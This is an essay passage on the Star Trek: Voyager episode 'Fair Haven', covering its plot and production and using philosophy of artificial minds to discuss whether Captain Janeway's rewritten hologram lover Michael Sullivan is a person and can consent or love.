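# Star Trek: Voyager's "Fair Haven" and Captain Janeway's romance with a hologram she rewrites

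## What happens in the episode, and why the writers chose a hologram

"Fair Haven", the eleventh episode of the sixth season of the American science-fiction series *Star Trek: Voyager*, first aired on 12 January 2000. Kathryn Janeway, captain of the starship Voyager, takes a liking to Michael Sullivan, the publican of a simulated Irish village. She rewrites parts of his character, deletes his wife and falls in love with him. The episode treats this as light romance, but the premise raises the questions of whether Sullivan is a person and whether he can love Janeway, or consent to a relationship with her, after she has rewritten him to please herself.

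Voyager is lost on the far side of the galaxy, about seventy years' travel from Earth, with a crew of roughly 140. Janeway commands everyone aboard, so she cannot take a lover from among them. The crew relaxes on the holodeck, a room that produces solid, interactive simulations of places and people. The simulated people are holograms, which in *Star Trek* are computer-run characters made of light and force fields. The ship's Emergency Medical Hologram, known as the Doctor, took over the sickbay when the human medical staff died, and over six years the crew has come to treat him as a colleague, unlike the other holograms. Janeway eventually talks to him about loving a hologram.

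### The story

Tom Paris, the ship's pilot and its keenest author of holodeck programs, has built Fair Haven, a small town on the Irish coast. In the opening scene he strolls through it with his friend Harry Kim and the Doctor, who plays the parish priest. A local drinker named Seamus tries to get a shilling from them, and Kim wins an arm-wrestling match in the pub. Janeway drops in, remarks that the harp on a sign is backwards, looks approvingly at the landlord and calls everyone back to work. *Janeway, Fair Haven and the Romantic Making of A Heroine*, an essay on the official *Star Trek* site, sets Fair Haven in the early nineteenth century, while the novelist and critic Keith DeCandido (2021), in *Star Trek: Voyager Rewatch*, sets it around 1900. Its railway station favours the later date.

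A storm that the crew calls a neutronic wavefront is approaching the ship. It has knocked out the warp drive, the faster-than-light engine, and is too wide to go around on the slower engines, so Janeway decides to hold the ship still and ride it out, which takes three days. Neelix, the cook and morale officer, suggests running Fair Haven around the clock so that anyone off duty can wander in, and Janeway agrees. As a result, the villagers now carry on with their lives between visits, though nobody discusses this at the time.

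Janeway goes back alone one evening and finds the pub empty except for Sullivan, the publican. She tells him her name is Katie. They share a pot of tea, play rings (a throwing game) and arm-wrestle. She is very taken with him, but then he introduces his wife, Frannie, and Janeway leaves, flustered. Soon afterwards Paris asks to extend the village into the second holodeck, and she agrees. She still cannot stop thinking about Sullivan.

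So she calls up his program and edits it. A hologram's traits sit in its subroutines, the parts of its program that each set a trait or a behaviour, and Janeway changes them by telling the computer what she would like. DeCandido describes some of the changes, and the m0vie blog's *Star Trek: Voyager – Fair Haven*, a long and mostly hostile review, supplies others. She alters five things:

- his education, which becomes the equivalent of a course at Trinity College, Dublin
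- his manner, which becomes more outspoken and more intellectual
- his height, which goes up by a few centimetres
- his face, which acquires two days' stubble
- his marriage, which she ends with the order "Delete the wife."

The education is odd for a man in his position. The m0vie blog points out that a Catholic villager would have needed a letter from his parish priest to attend Trinity, a Protestant university, and his neighbours might well have held it against him. The blog review *Fair Haven* (2025) adds that a man with that schooling would hardly be tending a village bar. Janeway makes the change for the sake of her own conversation with him, without considering how it fits the rest of his life. At first she is cheerful about it, joking, "Girl meets boy, girl modifies boy's subroutines."

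When Janeway next meets the new Sullivan, he is sitting at the railway station with a book of poetry. He mentions Jane Eldon, a poet the scriptwriter invented, and complains that her verse is too pastoral. The two get on far better than before. Chakotay, Voyager's first officer, finds them together, and Janeway is embarrassed. He later tells her she had no reason to be, and when she protests that Sullivan is a hologram, he replies, "I never let that stand in my way." At a party in the pub, she dances with Sullivan, then has the computer remove every other villager from the room and kisses him. They spend the night together.

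Then Janeway stops going to the holodeck. She recycles the poetry books she had made for herself and misses a meeting she had promised Sullivan. Because the program never switches off, he notices her absence. TrekCore's *Fair Haven Synopsis*, which reprints the official site's summary, describes him as confused and upset, demanding that Paris tell him where she is. He drinks in the pub, although Paris had programmed him not to drink, and starts a brawl that draws in villagers and crew. The Doctor, still in his priest's collar, tries to stop it with "Love thy neighbor!"

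News of the fight appals Janeway, and the Doctor coaxes the reason out of her. Their conversation contains nearly all of the episode's argument about what she has done. She is troubled less by Sullivan being made of light than by her ability to change him whenever she likes. When he snored, another woman would have elbowed him, but Janeway asks why she should bother when she could "simply access the computer and alter his vocal algorithms". In *Fair Haven*, a review published on the day of the broadcast, Hines (2000) takes her to be afraid of losing her grip on a reality in which nobody can have a lover made to order.

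The Doctor answers that a captain may not have a relationship with a member of her crew, so "A hologram may be the only logical alternative." "Photons and force fields, flesh and blood" are all the same to him so long as Janeway's feelings are real. He also says that humans generally "try to change the people they fall in love with", and asks what the difference is. Janeway replies that in her case the changing is literal. He doesn't really answer that, but he partly addresses it by urging her to stop controlling every aspect of the relationship and let it develop. This conversation comes late in the episode. According to the blog review *Fair Haven*, the affair itself gets going only after the halfway mark of the 43-minute episode, which leaves little time for anyone to think about it.

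The worst of the storm then hits. Kim proposes cutting a path through it with the ship's deflector beam, and Tuvok, the security officer, answers that this would take all their power. Janeway orders the crew to draw it from the transporters, replicators and holodecks. Kim objects that there is no time to shut the holodecks down properly: "We'd lose most of Fair Haven." Janeway pauses before going ahead, but it isn't much of a dilemma, because the alternative is losing the ship.

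Voyager survives, but about 90 per cent of the program is gone, and Paris expects to need six or seven weeks to rebuild it. DeCandido fairly objects that holodeck programs elsewhere in *Star Trek* can simply be saved and stored, and the script gives no explanation. Sullivan is among the parts Janeway chooses to keep. She calls him up once more and tells him she is going away for a while but can't say why. He answers, "I love you, Katie." After he is gone, she gives the computer a last instruction. DeCandido describes it as a ban on her ever modifying the character again. In the official summary, she locks herself out only of his behavioural subroutines, which would still let her change his height and stubble.

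### Making the episode

Robin Burger, who had joined *Voyager* as a producer that season, wrote the script, her first for the series. She had earlier written an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* as Robin Bernheim. Allan Kroeker directed. The production shot the village on "Little Europe", a backlot set at Universal Studios in California that had already stood in for a French town in the *Voyager* story "The Killing Game". Some of the same buildings are recognisable in both, according to notes relayed in MetaFilter's *Star Trek: Voyager: Fair Haven Rewatch* (2018). Kate Mulgrew played Janeway, and the Irish actor Fintan McKeown played Sullivan.

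*Voyager*'s writers kept giving the crew simulated places to relax because, as Gizmodo observes, a crew trying to get home through unknown space cannot just stop at a pleasant planet for shore leave. The first was a tavern, introduced in the first season by Michael Piller, one of the series' creators. The m0vie blog (2018) says he imagined it as somewhere for the characters to spend time together. A tropical resort followed, and then *Captain Proton*, a pastiche of old black-and-white adventure serials. By the sixth season the staff wanted something new. Bryan Fuller, one of the writers, told *Star Trek: The Magazine* in 2001 that before settling on the village of Fair Haven they had also considered a haunted castle, a film studio, an aircraft carrier and a drawing-room whodunnit in the manner of Agatha Christie.

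None of those settings has an obvious place for a barman in love, so Fuller's list suggests that the search for a new holodeck location was separate from any plan to find Janeway a partner. Richard Riehle, who played Seamus, remembers the romance coming first. In The A.V. Club's *Richard Riehle on his long career and short mustache*, an interview from many years later, he says the producers wanted a love interest for Janeway, that it "couldn't really be somebody on the ship", and that they created the village for that reason. Riehle was a guest actor recalling other people's decisions, so Fuller's list probably deserves more weight on the order of events. Both accounts could still be right if the romance and the need for a new set came up at about the same time.

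Riehle's reason for ruling out the crew is also the Doctor's reason in the story. Another reason was that *The Next Generation* already had an episode, "Lessons", about a captain who falls in love with a subordinate.

Fuller discussed Janeway's love life in general but did not say why this lover had to be a hologram. He conceded to the magazine *Cinefantastique* that "there is a double standard". Jean-Luc Picard, the captain in *The Next Generation*, had had a couple of dalliances and so had Janeway, but Fuller thought audiences would find it "less becoming" if she were forever jumping into bed with green aliens. He also saw "a certain tragic quality to someone in her position who is so isolated." She had begun the series with a fiancé on Earth, Mark, who gave up waiting and married someone else. Years of hints about her and Chakotay had not led to a romance. In the fifth season she had a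 brief involvement with an alien inspector named Kashyk in "Counterpoint", which Fuller considered one of the best episodes of that year.

Kashyk is a problem for both accounts because he was neither a member of the crew nor a hologram. The m0vie blog argues from his example that the writers could have brought in a guest from outside, as other *Star Trek* series did for their captains. The double standard might explain why they rarely did so, but not why they turned to a simulated man instead. The closest thing to a direct answer comes second-hand from Mulgrew, who told *Star Trek: Monthly* that the writers had seriously considered a human partner and decided it would be "more provocative to this particular audience to go with the science fiction slant."

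A hologram may also have been more practical, though neither Fuller nor Riehle mentions this. Voyager leaves almost everyone it meets behind within an episode, so an alien lover could hardly become a regular, but a hologram travels with the ship. Benjamin Sisko, who commands a space station in *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, could court and marry a recurring guest character because his station stayed where it was. A love interest who could return would have suited the producers, who Riehle says hoped to make a number of further episodes exploring the relationship the following year. But Sullivan came back only once, six weeks later, in a sequel called "Spirit Folk", and then, in Riehle's words, "the writers went an entirely different way".

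## Whether Michael Sullivan is a person

By the end of "Fair Haven", Sullivan is acting like a man with a broken heart. How much that should trouble Janeway depends on whether he is "real", which could mean three things. He might be sentient, so that his experiences feel good or bad to him. He might be a person, with the standing of a human adult, whose life and choices others must respect. Sentience alone wouldn't make him a person, since a mouse can suffer but doesn't have that standing. Or "real" might mean that the crew treats him as a person, though they could be wrong about whether he is one. Janeway is inconsistent in how she treats him. She comes back to say a proper goodbye, but she also switched off a pub full of his neighbours to get him alone.

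### The evidence on screen

Most of the evidence that Sullivan feels anything comes after Janeway stops visiting. He drinks, though Paris never programmed him to, and Neelix blames "a glitch in his subroutine". The Doctor reports that after the brawl Sullivan climbed a tree and shouted Janeway's name until Neelix talked him down, a scene that Epsicokhan (2000), in *Jammer's Review*, thought "worth picturing". Sullivan also declares his love. The m0vie blog rejects Neelix's explanation and takes the drinking as a hint that Sullivan can exceed his programming. It takes the farewell as a sign that the writers believed in his love and meant it to be more than an approximation.

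That may well be what the writers meant, but the drinking is weaker evidence than it looks. Software without feelings often does things its author tried to prevent. A holodeck character also has to respond to whatever visitors say and do, most of which its author can't foresee. Christopher L. Bennett, commenting under DeCandido's rewatch of "Spirit Folk", compares this with early text games, which frustrated him because they recognized so few replies. He thinks a convincing character would need to be able to respond to a very wide range of input, with any restrictions added as a separate layer. If Sullivan works like that, "no drinking" was a restriction added to a character who otherwise does what a jilted publican in a story would do, and the restriction failed. He could then drink without feeling heartbroken, though this doesn't rule out that he was.

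Sullivan's grief and his declaration of love are weak evidence for a different reason, now familiar from chatbots. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that systems trained on enormous amounts of human writing can mimic the signs of feeling so well that those signs no longer tell us much. A machine trained on thousands of love stories will say "I love you" at the right moment whether or not it feels anything. Birch thinks such systems might still have some very alien kind of consciousness, but their human-sounding talk would do little to reveal it. Sullivan is in much the same position. Paris wanted a believable Irish village, and a believable villager would act upset if a woman left him without explanation.

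There may also be no separate Sullivan who has feelings. A poster on the Straight Dope message board points out that a ship's main computer runs the holodeck, so if anything there is sentient, it is the ship. On this reading, one computer plays Sullivan, Frannie and all their neighbours, as an actor plays a part. It need not feel the emotions it portrays, and nobody dies when the program ends.

Comparing Sullivan to a part played by an actor is apt, but it would also exclude the Doctor, who usually runs on the ship's computer too and whom few viewers would call a part the ship is playing. To keep up the role of Sullivan for days, the computer must track what he remembers, wants and believes, and let each of these affect the others. An actor does that with his own mind, which remains when he stops playing the part. If the computer has no such mind, then either nobody feels anything or the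 role itself does, and "Fair Haven" doesn't establish which.

### What the villagers notice in "Spirit Folk"

The sequel, first shown on 23 February 2000 and written by Bryan Fuller, supplies more evidence. Paris has rebuilt the village and is running it around the clock again. He crashes a vintage car and has the computer mend it, and Seamus sees the repair. Then, as a prank, Paris turns a villager, Maggie O'Halloran, into a cow as Harry Kim is kissing her, and Seamus and another man see it. Soon everyone in the pub has a story about the visitors, such as Kim changing the weather or the priest vanishing. The villagers conclude that the crew are fairy folk.

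Holodeck characters normally miss such things because a perceptual filter in their program stops them noticing that their world is simulated. According to *Spirit Folk* (Hines, 2000), constant running and Paris's realistic improvements damaged the filters. DeCandido recounts that when Paris and Kim call up Sullivan's program to repair it, they expect a lifeless image but get Sullivan himself, who sees their uniforms and realises he is not in Fair Haven. The repair fails. The villagers capture Paris and Kim and later the Doctor, whom they hypnotise into telling them the truth. Sullivan then puts on the Doctor's mobile emitter, which lets a hologram leave the holodeck, and the crew beam him to the bridge by mistake.

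TrekCore's *Spirit Folk* page describes the villagers as having developed "enough sentience" to accuse the crew of witchcraft. "Sentience" is the wrong word, because noticing a cow where a woman stood a moment ago takes perception and reasoning, and neither requires subjective experience. The villagers may not have developed much, either. If Bennett is right about how the characters work, they could notice such things from the start, and the filter had been hiding that ability. Another commenter on the same page guesses the reverse, that characters ignore oddities by default and realism is an optional addition. The difference matters because, on Bennett's version, the Sullivan of "Fair Haven" already had the mind he shows in the sequel.

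Sullivan has quite a capable mind. Hines mentions that he nearly fools Paris and Kim by pretending to be oblivious, which requires him to work out what they believe and how to keep them believing it. His trip to the bridge also counts against the idea that he is only a role the ship plays, since he is still Sullivan when a portable device projects him. None of this shows that he can suffer, but if he can, it makes him look more like a person in other respects.

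The crew continues to treat him inconsistently. B'Elanna Torres, the chief engineer, wants to cut the holodeck's power to rescue Paris and Kim, and reminds a reluctant Janeway that she can reprogram Sullivan but not them. Janeway answers that the crew's feelings for the villagers are real. She then talks to the villagers, as one would with people, and persuades them to release the prisoners. But she tells them that the crew are time travellers, and nobody explains to the villagers that they are holograms.

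### History or capacity

In January 2000, before the sequel, Epsicokhan proposed treating holograms as real people only if they were "long-term social participants who were created or permitted to grow as artificial lifeforms". His examples were the Doctor and Vic Fontaine, a singer in a simulated Las Vegas lounge in *Deep Space Nine* who knows he is a hologram and befriends the station's crew. He considered an ordinary holodeck character only an elaborate computer simulation. He worried that a more generous rule would raise questions no single story could handle, starting with where and when sentience begins.

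Under this rule, Sullivan doesn't qualify in "Fair Haven", because Janeway has known him for only days and nobody set out to create a new form of life. But leaving the program running is one way of permitting a character to grow, whatever the crew intended. Vic's program also runs non-stop, though the m0vie blog notes that *Deep Space Nine* had a reason rooted in character for leaving it on, whereas *Voyager* used a storm. The blog argues elsewhere that *Voyager* implies any hologram could become sentient with enough time and experience, so creating one ought to be a momentous occasion. If so, Neelix's suggestion to keep the pub open all night would have been a serious proposal, because it gave the characters more time to develop.

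If a hologram's standing depended on a long history, the crew could also avoid the problem by resetting the village every evening, so that no villager ever lasted long enough to count. That seems a poor reason to think the resets harmless, because someone can be in pain even on the first day of his existence.

Some *Star Trek* holograms did not have to wait to be considered sentient. DeCandido, who thinks most holograms are not sentient, names three who are: the Doctor, Vic and Professor Moriarty. Moriarty, a Sherlock Holmes villain in *The Next Generation*, became self-aware after a crewman asked the computer for an opponent able to defeat the android Data. *Voyager* has a similar case in "Flesh and Blood", shown ten months after "Fair Haven". The Hirogen, a species of hunters, use holograms as prey. *Flesh and Blood* (2021), a Tor.com recap, describes how a Hirogen named Donik made the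 holograms self-aware so that the hunts would be more interesting, and how they then killed the hunters and escaped. In a *Jammer's Review* of December 2000, Epsicokhan himself calls these holograms sentient. This is consistent with his rule, which was about who counts as a person. But holograms hunted like animals are not really long-term social participants, and if they can suffer, they already have a claim on the hunters that his rule doesn't account for.

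Philosophers who write about artificial beings mostly judge them by what they can feel, think and do. In *Reality+*, David Chalmers (2022) asks the reader to imagine replacing a brain's cells one at a time with simulated cells that do the same job. The person's behaviour would not change, and it is hard to believe that their experience would fade, or vanish at one particular cell, while they went on talking. Chalmers concludes that a good enough simulation of a brain would be conscious, and that such people would matter morally. He thinks a being can matter morally without feeling pleasure or pain. He imagines conscious beings who never feel good or bad, whom he calls Vulcans after Mr Spock's unemotional species, and thinks it would still be wrong to kill them.

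Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, reach a similar conclusion without a theory of consciousness. They argue that if two beings deserve different treatment, some relevant difference between them must explain why. An artificial being could in principle be like us in every relevant way, and would then deserve the same consideration as we do. They count psychological and social differences as relevant, but not what a being is made of. The social life that interests Epsicokhan may therefore matter somewhat, though a being without friends would still have a psychology to consider.

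Neither argument establishes that Sullivan is a person. Chalmers's works for a copy of a brain, and there is no sign that Paris copied anybody's. Schwitzgebel and Garza's depends on Sullivan being like us inside, and nobody on the ship knows whether he is. Both arguments still help with what to look for. Sullivan's capacities should decide whether he is a person, and a long history is useful mainly as evidence of them, because years of learning and surprising one's friends are harder to explain by a script than three unhappy days in a pub.

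Even after years, a hologram may not be able to convince a court that it is a person. In "Author, Author" (April 2001), the Doctor writes an interactive novel about the mistreatment of holograms. His publisher, Ardon Broht, releases a draft against his wishes and argues that a hologram has no rights. At the hearing, Janeway calls the Doctor "a person as real as any flesh and blood I have ever known". She had come to this view in an earlier episode, which *Latent Image* (2021) recaps. She also recalls the time he disobeyed her and endangered the ship, and says that it was human of him. His disobedience is a better example of exceeding one's programming than Sullivan's pint, because the Doctor knew his orders and had reasons for breaking them.

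The arbitrator grants that the Doctor shows intelligence, creativity, ambition and fallibility. He asks whether these traits are real or the Doctor is programmed to simulate them, and answers, in TrekCore's transcription, "To be honest, I don't know." He declines to rule that the Doctor is a person under the law, but extends the legal definition of an artist to include him, which gives the Doctor control of his book and obliges Broht to recall it. DeCandido complains that nobody mentions Data, whose hearing in *The Next Generation* should have been the obvious precedent.

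The last scene of "Author, Author" is more interesting for Sullivan's case. Other copies of the Doctor's original program are doing manual labour in a processing plant, and one recommends the novel to another. They began with the same abilities as the Doctor but have not had his seven years aboard Voyager. If personhood depends on history, he might be a person while they might be equipment, but if it depends on capacity, they can already feel whatever he could feel on his first day.

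### The Doctor's line about photons

The Doctor, himself a hologram, has more at stake in this question than anyone else aboard, so his advice to Janeway in "Fair Haven" is surprising. He is right that it makes no difference whether a lover is made of photons or flesh, and Schwitzgebel and Garza would agree. But Hines quotes him as adding the condition "as long as your feelings are real", which concerns only Janeway's feelings. Nobody in the scene doubts that she has them, but they are no evidence that Michael has any, just as readers' real tears over a character in a novel are no evidence that the character exists.

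If Janeway had felt nothing and Sullivan had adored her, the relationship would have lacked what mattered by the Doctor's standard, even though Sullivan would have been the one getting hurt. The Doctor also says that Sullivan is as real as Janeway needs him to be, to which Epsicokhan responds, "But is he?" The Doctor would hardly accept that test for himself. DeCandido recalls that many of the crew treated him badly in the early days. If the Doctor is a person now, it isn't because the crew came to need him to be one.

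The speech makes more sense as advice to a lonely captain. The blog review *Fair Haven* calls it the best scene in the episode because it takes seriously the idea that feelings matter "even when they are attached to fiction". But the Doctor has given Janeway no reason to worry about Sullivan if he is fiction. If he is a person, somebody should have asked about the wife Janeway deleted from the program.

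### The dilemma about Frannie

According to a reader's comment on the m0vie blog's review, the online reviewer SFDebris objects that if Sullivan were a real person, Janeway became a murderer when she erased his wife, Frannie. Paris made both characters for the same village on the same computer. If such holograms are persons, Janeway killed a woman for being in the way when she said "Delete the wife." If they are only simulations, Sullivan's heartbreak gives him no claim on Janeway. The writers play the deletion for laughs and the farewell for tears, which works only if Sullivan is a person and Frannie is not.

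If the villagers were persons, Frannie would not be the only casualty, since most of the village was lost when Janeway cut the power. Hines mocks Kim for having the "temerity" to object at such a moment, but Kim would then be the only officer who spoke up for the villagers.

Sullivan could be a person even if Frannie was not, if something changed him. Donik's holograms show that an edit can make a character self-aware, and Janeway edited Sullivan just as she was removing Frannie. But she gave him a better education and a more outspoken manner, and a person needs neither to feel things. The blog review *Fair Haven* describes him as kind, patient and funny before she edits him. The extra days his program ran are a slightly better explanation, since Frannie was gone by then. But he would have had to become sentient within about three days, and his neighbours had the same three days in which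 to do so.

Another option is to deny that Sullivan must be either a person or a thing. Moral status, the standing a being has when its interests count for their own sake, may come in degrees. If the villagers are sentient without being persons, Sullivan's misery matters, as a dog's would, and Janeway was wrong to disappear on him. Deleting Frannie was also wrong, but it wasn't murder. This removes the contradiction but makes the romance harder to defend, because a being with roughly the moral status of a dog is not a suitable lover for Janeway.

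It is also possible that deletion isn't death. If the computer kept a copy of Frannie, she might be closer to asleep than dead, and Paris could wake her. He doesn't seem to have done so. Among the villagers' actors listed in DeCandido's cast notes for "Fair Haven", only Frannie's does not return for the sequel.

Janeway could not have known which of these was true, but if there was any serious chance that Frannie was a person, deleting her for convenience was reckless, especially when Janeway could have asked the computer for an unmarried character. Cutting the holodeck's power to save the ship is easier to defend.

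## Whether a rewritten hologram can consent or love

If Sullivan is only a simulation, Janeway needed nobody's permission to spend the night with him. If he is a person, he had to agree to it, and he did seem willing. But Janeway had rewritten him first, which gives rise to an argument against her:

1. Sex with a person requires that person's valid consent.
2. Consent is not valid when the partner who benefits engineered the wants behind it.
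3. Janeway engineered the wants behind Sullivan's consent.
4. So Sullivan's consent was not valid.

Romy Eskens's *Is Sex With Robots Rape?* (2017) lists three conditions for valid consent that most philosophers working on the subject accept. The person must know and understand the relevant facts, must agree without coercion or other undue influence, and must be able to grasp what the act means and weigh its risks and benefits. Eskens adds that a robot lacking these abilities neither consents when programmed to say yes nor refuses when programmed to struggle. Sullivan's apparent willingness is therefore weak evidence that he consents.

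### Whether Janeway needed his consent

Darren Mooney, who writes the m0vie blog, thinks most holograms have no self-awareness and that using them as technology is perfectly reasonable. He sees nothing immoral in Janeway "choosing to provide her vibrator with two days of stubble". A commenter on MetaFilter's rewatch likewise regards the affair as masturbation, says this is fine, and disagrees with the Doctor's claim that a hologram is no different from a real man. Both deny that Sullivan is a person, without denying that persons must consent.

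Eskens would agree with them about a hologram that feels nothing, but her argument gives Janeway less leeway. She asks why sex with a robot might be permissible when sex with an animal or an unconscious human is not, since none of them can consent. Her answer is that a robot without feelings or self-awareness has no moral status, meaning that it doesn't matter for its own sake, so nobody needs its consent. She warns that this would change if robots became sentient. She also rejects two other explanations. If the reason were that robots are artificial, a human's consent would matter less with every artificial body part. The reason can't be that the robot comes to no harm either, because violating an unconscious person is gravely wrong even if the victim never finds out and suffers no effects.

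On this view, Janeway's romance with Sullivan is acceptable only if he feels nothing. If he is sentient but not a person, he may be unable to give valid consent, and she should not have pursued him.

Mooney also sees that his defence fits badly with the end of the episode, where the writers seem to want Sullivan's love to be real. He finds this "creepy" and suspects a double standard. Vash, an adventurer who has a holiday romance with Picard in *The Next Generation*, never had to say she loved him to justify the romance. Janeway could also have had a harmless fling with a device, but then the episode couldn't have had its farewell scene.

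A holodeck romance can also wrong someone other than the hologram. In "Booby Trap" (1989), Geordi La Forge, the chief engineer in *The Next Generation*, has the computer simulate Leah Brahms, a living engineer who helped design his ship's engines. He grows fond of the simulation and kisses it. In "Galaxy's Child" (1991), the real Brahms comes aboard, discovers the program and is furious. Nobody had asked for her consent, and her complaint is valid whether or not the hologram felt anything.

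Reginald Barclay, a shy engineer on the same ship, also makes holograms of his colleagues, but the usual worry is that he is harming himself. In "Pathfinder", the *Voyager* episode before "Fair Haven", he retreats into a simulation of Janeway's crew. Epsicokhan cites "Pathfinder" when he says that *Star Trek* has generally treated hiding in the holodeck as unhealthy and fruitless. Janeway's case is milder than either man's. Sullivan is not a copy of anyone, as far as we know, so if she wronged anybody, it was one of the villagers. She also stops visiting of her own accord after what she calls "a memorable three days".

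### Wants that someone else built

The obvious objection to the claim about engineered wants is that nobody chooses what to want. Evolution, parents and luck have shaped everyone's tastes. A man whose schoolmaster taught him to love poetry may fall for a woman who quotes it, and his consent is still valid. If any outside influence on what a person wants were enough to invalidate their consent, nobody could consent to anything.

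The philosopher Steve Petersen takes this thought much further. His *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007) defends designing intelligent robots that want to serve human ends. His *Designing People to Serve* (2011) describes the Person-o-Matic, an imaginary machine that makes artificial people out of metal or biological molecules, with almost any appetites built in. Writing for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher John Danaher explains the argument, starting with the easiest case. Pressing the button to make a biological person with unpredictable desires seems permissible, because parents already do much the same thing. Anyone who objects to pressing another button then has to explain what makes it worse.

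In *Is it good for them too?*, Petersen (2016) applies this reasoning to robots designed for sex. He thinks such a robot could have pleasures and desires quite different from a human's and might love its work, so we go wrong when we picture a human forced into sex work from childhood. He considers only whether the robot's life would be bad for the robot, and leaves open whether building it might be wrong for other reasons.

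On his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), Danaher discusses a reply from the philosopher Maciej Musiał, who argues that designing a person compromises that person's autonomy and equality and makes him a product. Janeway and Sullivan are unequal, since she can change his program and he has no such power over her. But Musiał's argument would also count against Paris, who created Sullivan.

Petersen's own position is more awkward for Janeway. The robots he describes are created with their desires already in place. He says that "brainwashing" robots that had begun with other desires would have thwarted those desires and been wrong. Sullivan was already running a pub and married to Frannie when Janeway rewrote his program. Petersen also calls it "at least a bit shady" to design a robot that desires one particular person and could never be happy with anyone else. Janeway didn't ask for that,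 but Sullivan comes uncomfortably close to it when he is up a tree shouting her name.

Brainwashing seems to differ from ordinary influence in who benefits, how precise the change is and whether the person can refuse it. Benefiting from the change isn't enough to make it brainwashing. Someone who learns to cook to win over a neighbour is creating a want for his own advantage, and nobody thinks this voids the neighbour's consent. Precision makes the influence more troubling, because parents and teachers can only push in a general direction, while Janeway can choose the exact trait she wants.

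The chance to refuse probably matters most. Suppose that a couple who have grown bored with each other knowingly drink a love potion together. Although its effect is precise and they both benefit, their consent afterwards seems valid. If one of them had slipped the potion into the other's tea, the other's consent wouldn't be valid.

The claim about engineered wants is therefore too broad. It should cover only wants that someone puts into another person without his agreement and without a chance to judge them. Upbringing is still a hard case, since infants can't agree to it, but parents can't install a desire, and their children often grow up to reject what they were taught. The narrower claim excludes the amorous cook, but Janeway's conduct is still wrong under it if she gave Sullivan the wants he acted on.

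### What the edits changed

None of Janeway's edits programmed the hologram to love her. The extra height and the stubble make him more attractive to her but do not change what he wants. Redshirts Always Die's *Did Fair Haven change Captain Janeway in Star Trek* (2023) describes her as changing him "into the man she wants", which is different from making him want her. His new education gives them something to talk about, so it probably made him more likely to enjoy her company, but he could still have found her dull. His more outspoken manner, if anything, makes him better able to turn her down.

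Hines describes Janeway as changing Sullivan's behaviour to satisfy her idea of an "ideal man", and her speech about his snoring suggests that she may have kept adjusting him after the affair began. He would have had no chance to refuse an edit made while he slept, though an edit to stop his snoring would not have made him want her.

Deleting Frannie is much more serious. As long as Sullivan had a wife, he had a good reason to say no. Suppose someone erased a husband's memory of his marriage and then seduced him. He might be acting on desires entirely his own, but he would have a serious complaint if his memory came back. Sullivan's consent is suspect because, as far as we can tell, Janeway removed the want that stood in her way, rather than engineering the wants behind his consent.

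Sullivan's readiness to be kissed may have come from Paris, or from the way holodeck characters generally work. DeCandido thinks the holodeck exists for self-indulgence and finds it reasonable to create characters to flirt or sleep with. If Sullivan is such a character, somebody built in his willingness before Janeway met him. That alone wouldn't make her innocent, any more than a man may take advantage of a woman because it was his friend who drugged her drink. Unlike Sullivan before Paris wrote him, though, the woman had wants of her own for the drug to override. Petersen would probably say that Sullivan came into the world friendly, while Musiał would object to designing him at all. Neither could easily excuse what Janeway did about Frannie.

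### What Sullivan doesn't know

Even if Janeway had never altered his program, Sullivan would still have known too little to give valid consent. The false name matters least, since "Katie" is a fair short form of Kathryn and people can validly consent to a night with a stranger whose name they never learn. Her being a captain matters more, because she commands the people who run his world. But the facts most likely to change his mind are that his world is a simulation, that she can rewrite him, and that she has already done so and removed his wife.

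A human who has been lied to might find out, or at least understand the truth when he heard it. Sullivan's perceptual filter normally prevents him from doing either. Janeway didn't write the filter, but she relies on it when she makes all his neighbours vanish at the party and then kisses him. Without the filter, he would notice the disappearance and be alarmed.

Janeway could have fixed this problem by having Sullivan's filter switched off, telling him everything and asking him what he wanted. He understands a good deal about the visitors in "Spirit Folk" once the filter fails. In *Robot sex and consent*, Lily Frank and Sven Nyholm (2017) consider whether robots that can consent to sex are conceivable, possible and desirable. They give reasons for answering yes and no to each question, and examine how consent depends on free will and consciousness. In Sullivan's case, the crew might have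 the most trouble with whether the ability to consent is desirable, because he could then also refuse Janeway and ask for his wife back.

### "What's the difference?"

The Doctor says that humans "usually try to change the people they fall in love with" and asks what the difference is. Janeway has already partly answered him with her story about the hologram's snoring. If she elbows him in the ribs, he wakes up, learns that he snores, and can apologise, deny it or complain about one of her habits. If she alters his vocal algorithms instead, he stops snoring and never knows why. Ordinary attempts to change a lover need his cooperation and often fail, and he can try to change her in return.

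The Doctor ought to know the difference, because Janeway has had his own memory altered. In "Latent Image", shown a year earlier, he finds signs of an operation on Harry Kim that he must have performed but can't remember. After his memory of finding them is deleted, he sets his camera to take pictures automatically and discovers that Janeway deleted it. In DeCandido's recap, he accuses her of violating his very self. She explains that he once had two equally injured patients and time to save only one. He chose Kim, who was his friend, and Ensign Ahni Jetal died. The guilt caused a breakdown that the crew couldn't fix, so Janeway had the memory erased, and she says she would do it again.

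Janeway compares the Doctor to a replicator in need of repair. Seven of Nine, a crew member who is part machine, asks whether Janeway would disregard Seven's wishes in the same way, and this changes Janeway's mind. She tells the Doctor the truth and lets him work through it, with someone always at his side.

Janeway had a far better excuse for altering the Doctor than for altering Sullivan, because the ship needed its only doctor and he was in distress. It was still wrong to do it without his knowledge. Mooney thinks treating a self-aware hologram as she treats Sullivan would be "hugely problematic" for the reasons explored in that episode. Sullivan also had nobody to speak up for him, as Seven did for the Doctor. The Doctor was well placed to do so, but he reassured Janeway instead.

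Janeway worries that having so much control makes the love unreal. Epsicokhan agrees that the experience seems phony in large part because she can make Sullivan more "perfect". One reason is that she can't learn much from his affection. If she would have edited any answer she disliked, his saying yes mainly shows that she is happy with the settings.

Another reason concerns her love for him. In a companion piece, *From Sex Robots to Love Robots* (2017), Nyholm and Frank discuss three things people tend to want from mutual love: a good match, being valued as a particular individual, and a steadfast commitment. Janeway has given herself a good match. But it is hard to value a man as a particular individual while treating each of his traits as something to revise. Commitment also usually involves putting up with a partner's faults, which she doesn't have to do because she can rewrite him.

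If Sullivan can feel anything, his love for Janeway might still be real even though his consent was invalid. She made him good company, but as far as we know she never told the computer to make him miss her. A man can sincerely love a woman who has lied to him about nearly everything, and Sullivan could likewise mean it when he says "I love you, Katie", even though he has no idea who she is.

### The same man or a replacement

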